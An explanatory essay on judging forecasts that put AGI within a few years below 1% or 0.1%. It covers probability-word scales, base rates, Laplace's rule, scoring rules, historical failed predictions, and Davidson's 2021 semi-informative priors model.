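# How to judge a forecast that AGI within a few years is extremely unlikely

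## What a forecast of "extremely unlikely" claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition, and forecasts vary with the definition used. Forecasters usually give a probability that AGI will arrive within a certain period, called the horizon, such as a 20% chance by the end of 2032. Some put the chance of AGI within five to twenty years below 1%, or even below 0.1%.

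Giving AGI within a few years a probability as low as 0.1% is a stronger claim than saying it may well take longer, or probably will. Someone who gives AGI by 2032 a 40% chance accepts the weaker claim, and so does someone who gives it 5%. Unsolved research problems and missed deadlines support the weaker claim quite easily. Whether they also support a figure such as 0.1% depends on what that figure commits a forecaster to.

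### Fermi's ten percent

In early 1939, two physicists at Columbia University, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, disagreed about whether a ten percent chance was "remote". Leo Szilard had just learned that uranium atoms split when they absorb a neutron. If the splitting atoms also gave off neutrons, those could split more atoms, causing a chain reaction and perhaps making a bomb possible. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the idea quiet, and he asked Rabi to talk to Fermi about it. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons, and hence of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and compared it to a doctor's warning about pneumonia.

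The wording comes from tapes Szilard made some twenty years later, so it may not be exact. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and found them in one afternoon. That doesn't show that Fermi's estimate was bad, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Rabi objected to the word, not the estimate, because it made a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe sound safe to ignore.

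Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant taking every precaution as if one would happen. A probability of ten percent doesn't determine which policy is right, because the right precautions also depend on what is at stake. Similarly, a forecaster can be right that AGI within a few years is unlikely without settling what anyone should do about it.

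### What official scales do with the words

Several public bodies have tried to tie such words to numbers. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "exceptionally unlikely" as a 0–1% chance, and a footnote allows "extremely unlikely" as an additional term for 0–5%. Each range includes the narrower ones, and the boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. An event with a 0.5% chance is therefore exceptionally unlikely, extremely unlikely, very unlikely (0–10%) and unlikely (0–33%). An author who picks "extremely unlikely" has excluded chances much above 5% but has not said how far below 5% the chance lies.

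American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It puts "remote" and "almost no chance" at 1–5%. Its scale runs from 1% to 99%, so it has no term for 0.1%. British analysts use a "probability yardstick". In the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), "remote chance" covers everything from just above zero to about 5%, and the next term, "highly unlikely", begins at about 10%.

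| Scale | Lowest terms | Range | Term for Fermi's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (Mastrandrea and colleagues) | exceptionally unlikely; extremely unlikely | 0–1%; 0–5% | very unlikely |
| US Directive 203 (ODNI) | remote; almost no chance | 1–5% | very unlikely; highly improbable |
| UK yardstick (UK government) | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | highly unlikely |

Fermi's 10% would not count as remote on either of the two intelligence scales, and none of the three scales has a word that distinguishes 1% from 0.1%. The British guidance justifies using words on the grounds that analysts mostly lack quantitative data and a figure would look more precise than it is. But *Value of precision* found that rounding numerical forecasts to the phrases recommended for intelligence work consistently makes them less accurate, and that this loss does not depend on extreme probabilities.

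Emergency planners distinguish more finely between low probabilities. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes how British departments score the likelihood of a disaster from 1 to 5, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for attacks. Each step up the scale means a likelihood about five times higher. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), an English county's emergency-planning site, lists the bands as under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. According to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a hazard is included in the national assessment if it has at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years. That is 0.005%, a twentieth of 0.1%. British planners thus consider some hazards worth studying even though they are much less likely than AGI is on even the lowest of the forecasts above.

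Both intelligence guides also separate probability from confidence. Probability is how likely the event is, and confidence is how sound the basis for the estimate is. American analysts are not allowed to state both in the same sentence. The separation works well for an estimate of 40%, which could turn out too high or too low. It works less well for 0.1%, because an estimate that low has almost no room to fall, so any doubt about its basis raises it.

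### Ten percent, one percent, a tenth of a percent

In a 2025 online exchange about AGI by 2032, "extremely unlikely" meant under 10% in one place and under 0.1% in another, a hundredfold difference. For comparison, the chance of tossing three heads in a row is 12.5%, which is common enough to be unremarkable, while the chance of tossing ten in a row is 1 in 1,024, or just under 0.1%.

A long forecast period makes it hard to see how small the yearly chance is. If the chance is the same each year, q, then the chance of at least one success in seven years is 1 − (1 − q)⁷. Setting this equal to the seven-year forecast and solving gives q.

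| Chance over seven years | Odds | Constant yearly chance | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | about 1.5% | about 67 years |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | about 0.14% | about 700 years |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | about 0.014% | about 7,000 years |

A forecaster who gives a 0.1% chance need not expect to wait 7,000 years for AGI, since hardly anyone believes the yearly chance will stay constant for centuries. She may think it is negligible now and will rise steeply after 2040. But then she needs a reason why the rise cannot start early, and that reason must be good enough to be wrong only one time in a thousand.

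### Where a probability comes from

Forecasters commonly begin with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Suppose a company is about to launch a new rocket, and 50 of the last 1,000 rocket launches failed. The base rate of failure is 5%. If 40 of those launches were maiden flights, and 16 of those 40 failed, the base rate for maiden flights is 40%. Both rates are correct, but they use different reference classes, the sets of past cases from which a forecaster takes the base rate. The forecaster can't determine by arithmetic alone which class suits the new rocket.

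Asking how often similar events have happened in similar circumstances (the base rate) seems to help forecasters. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) trained some of the forecasters in their tournament to do this, in a course that also covered averaging opinions, using statistical models and learning about common biases. About an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, but it is unclear how much of that effect came from using base rates rather than the rest of the course.

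An event that has never happened has a base rate of zero, but zero is a poor forecast, since every invention was once unprecedented. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids a forecast of zero. After s successes in n trials, it gives the next trial a probability of success of (s + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the new rocket has now flown eight times without failing. If a failure counts as a "success" in the formula, the chance of a failure on the ninth flight is (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%. This estimate falls slowly as flights without a failure accumulate, and takes 998 of them to reach 0.1%.

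The rule also covers several future trials. After n trials without a success, the chance of at least one success in the next m is m/(n + m + 1). If each year of work on an invention counts as a trial, then after 70 years without success, the chance of success in the next seven years is 7/78, or about 9%. For that chance to be as low as 0.1%, the work would need to have gone almost 7,000 years without success.

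A fair objection to this use of the rule is that it gives a probability of one half before the first trial, when n and s are both zero. An even chance of success in the first year is absurd for most inventions, so a forecaster may start from something much lower. If she does, a very low result comes mainly from that starting probability, and she has to defend it.

### How evidence moves it

The effect of new evidence on a probability is easiest to follow in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, meaning one chance for and nine against. The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds.

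We can reuse Fermi's 10% estimate, with invented figures for the apparatus. Suppose the apparatus shows a signal 90% of the time if splitting uranium releases neutrons, and 2% of the time if it doesn't, because of stray radiation. A signal then has a Bayes factor of 90/2, or 45. It raises the odds from 1:9 to 45:9, or 5:1, which is a probability of 83%. On the same evidence, a physicist who started at 1% would end at about 31%. One who started at 0.1% would end at about 4%, and would still think it very likely that there were no neutrons.

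A useful way to check a forecast of 0.1% is to ask the forecaster what result would bring them to even odds. That result would have to be 999 times more probable if AGI is near than if it isn't. If an impressive demonstration next spring would be enough, and such demonstrations are too common in worlds without AGI to meet that standard, then the forecaster probably never believed 0.1%.

To go from 10% to 0.1%, a forecaster needs evidence about 111 times more probable if AGI is not coming within the forecast period than if it is. Suppose a company predicted an AI milestone and missed it. Companies make rash predictions in either case, so the miss might be only twice as probable if AGI is far off. Seven pieces of evidence of that strength would be enough, since 2⁷ is 128, but only if they are independent. Seven missed deadlines that all result from one year of excessive optimism are closer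 to one piece of evidence than to seven.

### How forecasters keep score

Once the date has passed, a scoring rule compares the stated probability with what happened. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score, in its simplest form, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Under both rules, lower scores are better, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

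At the bottom of the probability scale the two rules behave very differently.

| Stated chance | Brier, event fails to happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event fails to happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

When the event does not happen, the Brier scores for forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by about 0.0001. That difference is negligible beside the average scores in Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016), which were 0.12 to 0.18 for the combined forecasts from members of the public on the site and 0.33 for random guessing. Even when the event happens, the two Brier scores are close, because 99% and 99.9% confidence in the wrong outcome receive nearly the same penalty. The logarithmic penalty in that case rises by 2.3 each time the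 forecast probability is ten times lower, and it has no upper limit.

Suppose two people forecast the same hundred unlikely events, one giving each event a 1% chance and the other 0.1%, and one of the events happens. Their total Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.990 and 0.998, so someone who looked only at those would judge the two forecasters about equally good. Their total logarithmic scores are further apart, at 5.60 and 7.01.

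There will be only one outcome on whether AGI arrives by a given date. If the date passes without AGI, the forecasters who said 10%, 1% and 0.1% will all look right, and the result will barely favour any of them over the others. The forecaster who said 0.1% gave that result a probability of 99.9%, and the one who said 10% gave it 90%, so the Bayes factor is 1.11 in favour of the forecaster who said 0.1%. If AGI does arrive by then, the Bayes factor is 100 in favour of the one who said 10%.

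### Why a track record cannot vouch for 0.1%

If events a forecaster called unlikely have happened about as rarely as she said they would, her next low probability may deserve some trust. This agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. Checking it at 0.1% takes an enormous number of forecasts.

The rule of three shows how many forecasts it takes to support a claim that a probability is very low. If an event has probability p on each of n independent occasions, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a value very close to 3/n. So if none of the events in n forecasts happens, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes about 30 such forecasts, below 1% about 300, and below 0.1% about 3,000. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster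 would usually fail the last test, because 3,000 events with a true chance of 0.1% each produce three occurrences on average, and none only about one time in twenty.

No public forecasting record has nearly enough questions to test a forecast of 0.1%. One of the best-known records comes from a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, which Moore and colleagues analysed. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, collected 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people over three years, but on only 344 questions, and forecasts on the same question succeed or fail together. Even if all 344 questions had asked about unlikely events and none of those events had happened, the rule of three would only put the true rate below roughly 0.9%, which is enough to support a forecast of 1% but not one of 0.1%.

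The tournament's results are encouraging on the whole. Moore and colleagues found that confidence exceeded accuracy by about three percentage points on average, and by about one point among forecasters who had both training and a team. But the excess was concentrated in the most confident forecasts, which include forecasts of 0.1%, so these averages may not hold for them. If forecasts of 0.1% were overconfident by even one point, the events would happen 1.1% of the time, eleven times as often as stated.

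Metaculus checked its own calibration on the first 48 questions to resolve, counting only its better predictors. Low probabilities were well calibrated, but events that users thought nearly certain happened less often than they had predicted. The lowest group covered forecasts from 1% to 5%, so the check didn't test forecasts of 0.1%, and 48 questions would have been too few to do so.

Scored forecasts are even scarcer over the years-long horizons of AGI forecasts, since most look ahead by only months. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that few scored public forecasts reach beyond about a year, and finds overconfidence very common among newer and less dedicated predictors. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on which a forecast made five years before resolution could be scored. Eight "extremely unlikely" forecasts without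 a miss would show only that the miss rate is below about 31%, at 95% confidence.

### What could support such a number

A forecast of 0.1% could still be right. People have good reason to assign far smaller probabilities to some events, such as a lottery ticket winning. But the support for 0.1% has to come from evidence about AGI itself, because the forecaster's record can't provide it.

The most common support for a probability of 0.1% or less is a large reference class. If only a handful of tens of thousands of comparable cases succeeded, a forecaster can get the figure by counting. A lottery is the extreme case, because one can count every ticket. This is hard to do for AGI because nobody has thousands of past attempts at a comparable invention to count, and a class that reaches the thousands by including every failed gadget is no longer comparable.

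A physical or logical barrier can justify a forecast of "extremely unlikely" without a count of past cases. Metaculus' *FAQ* lists the timing of eclipses among the things people can forecast at 99.9%, and that confidence comes from celestial mechanics, which rules out a missed eclipse. The equivalent for AGI would be showing that it needs something that cannot exist by the forecast date, such as more computation than anyone could physically build by then.

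The forecaster must also account for model error, the chance that the argument behind her number is mistaken. Suppose she is 99% sure of her barrier and would give AGI a 10% chance without it. Her 1% doubt contributes 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%, which is her whole allowance even if AGI is impossible when the barrier holds. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn those writing IPCC reports that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete understanding of the system. To stay well under 0.1%, she must be a good deal more than 99% sure of her argument, or have a second one that would still hold if the first failed.

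A forecaster who can't point to a barrier needs strong evidence against every route by which AGI could arrive in time. If there are five separate routes and each has a 0.1% chance, the total is about 0.5%, so keeping the total at 0.1% would require each to be near 0.02%. Metaculus users did better on unlikely events than on likely ones, and Metaculus suggested as one explanation that an unlikely event often has only one or a few ways of happening, which a forecaster can consider in turn. That reasoning applies to whether a parliament will pass a particular bill, but for AGI it holds only if the routes are few and the forecaster knows them all. One route is a method nobody has published yet, and she would have to put its chance at a few hundredths of a percent too.

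## Flight, nuclear energy and early AI: what failed predictions can show

People who argue about when AGI will arrive often cite old predictions that were badly wrong. Those who think a very low probability is rash can point to experts who dismissed an invention shortly before it arrived, while people who distrust short timelines can cite experts who promised human-level AI by dates long past. Both kinds of example came up in the 2025 exchange about AGI by 2032. Their strength as evidence depends on the exact wording of each prediction and on the many predictions that nobody remembers.

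### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In the summer of 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a new glider on the dunes of North Carolina. It produced much less lift than they had calculated, and their longest glide covered 389 feet. Wilbur later recalled that they were discouraged and that he predicted men would fly some day, but that "it would not be within our lifetime" (quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*). In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, he gave a different version: "I said to my brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years" (Great Aviation Quotes, *Predictions*). Orville remembered the remark as "not within a thousand years". The brothers flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903, about 28 months after the glider tests.

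None of the three versions includes a probability. If Wilbur meant that flight had a 50% chance of arriving within fifty years, and he thought the chance was the same each year, he was giving it about a 3% chance of arriving within 28 months. One surprise of that size would not discredit a forecaster. But if he meant that flight before 1951 was practically impossible, he was badly wrong.

Wilbur was pessimistic because the brothers suspected an error in either the lift measurements of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, or a standard coefficient in the lift formula. That autumn they measured the lift of small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel, and their next glider flew well. Wilbur knew more about the problem than almost anyone alive, but he still thought the obstacle would take decades to clear, and it took months.

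Others who knew less were more pessimistic. On 9 October 1903, a New York Times editorial compared engineers with birds, which had needed thousands of years to evolve flight, and predicted that engineers would need a million years or more. The first flight came 69 days later, according to IFLScience, a science news site.

### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that experiments had proved the hope of releasing energy by splitting atoms to be "moonshine", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933). In a fuller version of the remark, he called it moonshine to claim that anyone could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". According to a 1939 biography, he added that "we are not likely ever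 to be able to" make atomic energy commercially useful.

The version limited to present means and present knowledge was true. Only the "ever" was wrong, and Leo Szilard found a reason to doubt it after reading about the speech in a newspaper. As he crossed a London street, it occurred to him that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this idea to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke.

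Physicists at the time were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them. Most protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. A man who had never worked in nuclear physics later thought of a chain reaction, in which the splitting nuclei would supply the next particles themselves, so that objection would no longer apply. Rutherford had a good argument against the method he knew, but it didn't cover a method that nobody had yet thought of.

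Szilard didn't yet know which element would work. A wrong published figure for the mass of helium led him to suspect beryllium first, and the physicists he approached showed little enthusiasm. Even in early 1939, after the discovery that uranium splits, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten percent. The first one ran on 2 December 1942, more than nine years after the speech, and nuclear power stations came over a decade after that. A forecaster who said in September 1933 that there would be no chain reaction within seven years would have been right. The case is therefore strong evidence against forecasts that a technology will never arrive, but much weaker evidence against forecasts that it won't arrive in the next seven years.

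### Promises with a date

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made two of the best-known early predictions about AI. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965, according to *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online collection, he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Nothing close to that existed by 1985.

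In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Radiologists still had work in 2021, and in 2025 there was still no sign that they would soon lose it. People often retell Hinton's forecast as a prediction that radiologists would be out of work by 2021, but software could read scans better than radiologists without replacing them, and the ten years he allowed run until late 2026.

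Self-driving cars have a longer list of missed dates. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, recalls a 2012 promise that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. He uses it as a reason to doubt a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. The prediction failed in 2017 but has since come partly true, as cars with nobody at the wheel now carry paying passengers in some cities. However, one leading developer, Cruise, has shut down, and Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work until 2022, said in 2025 that there were still very few driverless cars and that people in remote centres helped to run them.

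The most disputed case dates from March 2025, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all the world's software, the 90% prediction had plainly failed by September 2025. That October he said it had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That standard is easier to meet, because a company that builds coding tools will use them sooner and more heavily than most.

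### Ninety-five dated predictions

People remember these cases because they make good stories. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a more systematic collection. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

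Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median for a group of experts. If someone had given a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

He and Kaj Sotala then tested two popular theories about AI forecasters. One is that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala rejected that theory because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The other theory, that AI is always about twenty years away, fit the data better. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The predicted dates also varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor forecasts, because experts do best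 at tasks that give them quick feedback, and people who predict human-level AI get almost none.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, which would suggest that expertise did not help. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this result came from a misread spreadsheet. The data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts' predictions. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were therefore counted in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, acknowledged the mistake and noted that Grace could find it because the data were public.

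Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by the forecasters' fields, and Grace published the result.

| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike, although they are too small for the exact percentages to mean much. People working directly on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. They may know more about it, or people who expect quick success may be more likely to choose that work, but the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

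The research project AI Impacts had cleaned the data before Grace published her correction. It removed duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions. The resulting *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* holds 65 predictions instead of 95, so a good part of the original count came from repetition. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a date in public tend to name one about a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys.

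The cluster of predictions at around twenty years ahead remains, at least roughly, after Grace's correction. This doesn't quite prove that forecasters ignore the evidence, even though the predicted date moves back as fast as time passes. A forecaster who gives AGI a 3% chance in every year will put her even-odds date about 23 years ahead, whether she is writing in 1970 or 2010. AI Impacts notes more generally that some reasonable beliefs about the date look the same after time has passed. The scatter in the predictions is harder to excuse, because forecasters whose dates lie fifty years apart can't all have good information.

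### The predictions nobody counts

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the full set. They found the two sets similar and took this as a sign that newer predictions probably contained the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why that conclusion doesn't follow.

In a simplified version of its example, three new forecasters make predictions in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000. Each time, one predicts AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By 2011 six of the predictions have failed: all three from 1980, two from 1990 and one from 2000. Three of the six were ten-year predictions, and only one was a thirty-year prediction. Short predictions come due first, so the failed predictions have shorter timelines on average than the full set, even though forecasters' habits never changed. If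 the failed predictions and the full set have similar timelines, as they did in the real data, the later forecasters must have behaved differently from the earlier ones.

The famous promises of early AI also came from unusually optimistic people. All six pre-1980 predictions in the data had shorter timelines than the overall median of 30 years. But when the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 colleagues in the early 1970s, their median answer was 50 years. Michie offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so the true median may have been lower. Still, a typical researcher of the time was much more cautious than Simon, so judging the field by its best-known quotations overstates how wrong it was.

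Dismissals of new technology are harder to count, because people forget the correct ones. The French astronomer Joseph de Lalande wrote in May 1782 that it was "entirely impossible for man to rise into the air and float there". Two men crossed Paris in a balloon in November 1783, and Great Aviation Quotes includes his remark because they proved him wrong. The same collection quotes George Cayley, an English pioneer of aeronautics, who wrote in 1809 that he was "perfectly confident" practical flight would come soon. Hardly anyone quotes the people who disagreed with him, although they were right for 94 years.

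Suppose a sceptic had announced at the start of every year from 1809 to 1903 that nobody would fly a powered aeroplane in the next seven years. She would have been right 88 times and wrong seven times, in the announcements from 1897 to 1903. That is a good record if she had called flight "unlikely", but being wrong 7% of the time is far too often if she had put the chance at 0.1%. The example is biased, though, because it uses an invention that did arrive. A sceptic who said the same about perpetual-motion machines would never have been wrong. To find out how often confident dismissals fail, someone would have to list proposed inventions before the outcomes were known, and then count the ones that came to nothing as well as the ones that succeeded.

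Lists of failed AI promises have the opposite bias. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* records 44 statements by 30 people, with a cut-off of 28 August 2026. It includes a prediction only if its deadline has passed and it has failed. Simon's chess prediction would qualify, but Kurzweil's correct 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000 would not. The success rate on such a list is therefore zero, however accurate forecasters are overall. Keenable also warns that some entries are less clear-cut than they look. Alan Turing's forecast was conditional on computer memory, Marvin Minsky denied saying what a magazine had quoted, and Shane Legg had only named the date he thought most likely.

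Even a complete list of failed AGI predictions would not show whether AGI is near, because until an invention arrives, every prediction of its arrival that has come due has failed. That was true of the aeroplane in 1902, and in 1996 of a computer that could beat the world chess champion in a match. Every prediction of AGI by 2025 has failed whether AGI arrives in 2030 or in 2080, so the Bayes factor between those dates is 1 and the list by itself doesn't favour either.

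### What thirty failures are worth

Even if we set all this aside and just count, there are too few failed predictions to show that the next one is extremely unlikely to be right. After thirty failures and no successes, the rule of succession gives the next prediction a 1/32 chance of being right, or about 3%. With Keenable's 44 statements, the chance is 1/46, or about 2%. A chance of 0.1% would require about 1,000 failures.

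In 1847, according to Great Aviation Quotes, the French writer M. de Marles argued that "the fruitlessness of a thousand attempts" had shown that no machine could lift itself into the air under its own power. If there really had been a thousand failed attempts, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next one a 1/1,002 chance of success, or about 0.1%. But inventors kept trying, and over another thousand attempts the rule gives a 1,000/2,001 chance of at least one success, or about 50%. The chance of flight within a given period therefore also depends on how many attempts people make, and can be much higher than 0.1%.

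A failed prediction is weaker evidence than a failed attempt such as a flying machine that crashed, because the attempt at least tested a design and not just someone's judgment. If a thousand newspapers had repeated Simon's date of 1985, there would have been a thousand failed predictions and no more evidence about how hard AI is. To get from thirty failures to a probability of 0.1% by counting, a forecaster would need nearly a thousand more independent failures. Predictions of AGI are nowhere near independent, since the single fact that AGI has not yet arrived makes all the expired ones false.

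Counting predictions also gives absurd results for predictions that are still open. Suppose ten people now predict AGI by 2032. After thirty failures, the rule gives a chance of 10/41, or 24%, that at least one of the ten will be right. If a hundred people make the same prediction, the chance rises to 100/131, or 76%, even though the extra predictions don't make AGI more likely.

The years of research without success are some evidence against AGI arriving soon. Suppose a forecaster is evenly split between two views, one giving AGI a 2% chance each year and the other 0.2%. Seventy years without AGI are about 3.6 times as probable on the second view, so her estimate of the chance of AGI in the next seven years falls from about 7% to about 4%. That fall comes from the seventy years without AGI, and it would be the same if nobody had ever made a prediction.

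The failed predictions are evidence about how accurate forecasters are. Chess took computers four times as long as Simon predicted, while flight took about a twentieth of the time Wilbur Wright predicted, even though he was building the machine himself. When the head of an AI company names a date a few months away, this record is good reason to expect the event later, or in a narrower form than the words suggested. Armstrong and Sotala similarly concluded from their data that there were strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any prediction of when AI will arrive.

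More uncertainty can raise a probability as well as lower it. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had encountered the view that repeated hype in the past should make us discount today's forecasts. Discounting makes sense for someone who gives AGI by 2032 an 80% chance because an executive promised it. Without the promise, she has to rely on her other evidence, which might support 30% or 3%. But someone who already says 0.1% should raise her estimate if she becomes more uncertain. Past failed promises are a reason to ignore confident dates, but they don't justify a probability below 1%.

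## A base-rate model of AGI: Tom Davidson's 2021 report

Laplace's rule of succession gives even odds of success in the first year of research, which is a poor starting point for estimating the probability of AGI after seventy years without it. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, kept the rule's structure but took the starting probability from the history of other inventions. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year how many people were working on AI, how much computation they used, and that nobody had built AGI yet. He then worked out what she could reasonably believe about the years ahead.

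Davidson defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A collection of narrow programs counts if they cover all the tasks between them. Most of his figures are for the end of 2036 because he wanted to compare them with a 2016 estimate by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who gave "transformative" AI a better than 10% chance within twenty years.

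### How the model works

Davidson's model treats each calendar year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. The count starts in 1956 because a summer conference at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field that year. Earlier years don't count as failures, because hardly anyone was trying. Davidson assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success.

The forecaster therefore needs an estimate for the first year, before she has seen any failures. Davidson called this the first-trial probability. It reflects how hard she would have expected AGI to be in 1956. After each year without AGI, she lowers her estimate for the next year.

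How far she lowers it depends on how sure she was to begin with. Davidson controlled this with the number of "virtual successes". With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one virtual success, she reasons as if she had watched 100 imaginary trials and seen one succeed. With ten virtual successes, she reasons as if she had watched 1,000 and seen ten succeed, so real failures lower her estimate less. After 100 years of failure, her estimate for the next year falls to 1/200 in the first case but only to 1/110 in the second. Davidson found the updates most reasonable with between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, and mostly used 1.

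### The formula

If a forecaster assumes one virtual success and gives the first trial a 1/N chance of producing AGI, she starts as if she had seen one success in N trials. After n real failures, she has one success in N + n trials, so she gives the next trial a chance of 1/(N + n). The chance of AGI over any period can be calculated from these per-trial chances.

The chance that the next trial fails is then (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it does fail, she has one more trial in her total, and the chance that the following trial also fails is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). To find the chance that the next m trials all fail, she multiplies m fractions of this kind:

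(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it. Only the first numerator and the last denominator survive, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's main example uses N = 300, with 64 failed years through 2020 and 16 more years through 2036. The formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, the figure in his report.

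With one virtual success, N − 1 is the number of years of research within which a forecaster in 1956 would have given even odds of AGI. The chance of AGI in a given number of years ahead is therefore that number divided by the sum of N − 1, the years that have already passed without AGI, and the years ahead. A forecaster who in 1956 would have given even odds within 299 years, and has since seen 69 years pass without AGI, gives the next seven years a chance of 7/(299 + 69 + 7).

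### Where the starting probability comes from

The model's forecast now depends on N. Davidson used four reference classes to estimate it, and he warned that all the arguments from them were fairly weak.

Davidson gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build and that experts consider feasible. AGI fits this description. A supplement to his report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists past advances of comparable ambition. In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. Steam took longer. The first commercial engine appeared in 1712, and steam supplied 80% of American power by 1860. The advances on the list took 78 years on average. If AGI resembles the quicker cases, a first-trial probability of 1/50 would be about right.

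Like a collection of famous wrong predictions, the list is a biased sample, because it includes only projects that worked. Davidson divided his conservative estimate by three to allow for the failures he had left out. He also allowed for the chance that AGI is harder than anything on the list, and arrived at 1/300, which gives AGI a 25% chance in its first century of research. The factor of three is a guess, since nobody has counted the failures. Someone who believes that thirty equally serious projects failed for each one that succeeded would want a much bigger correction.

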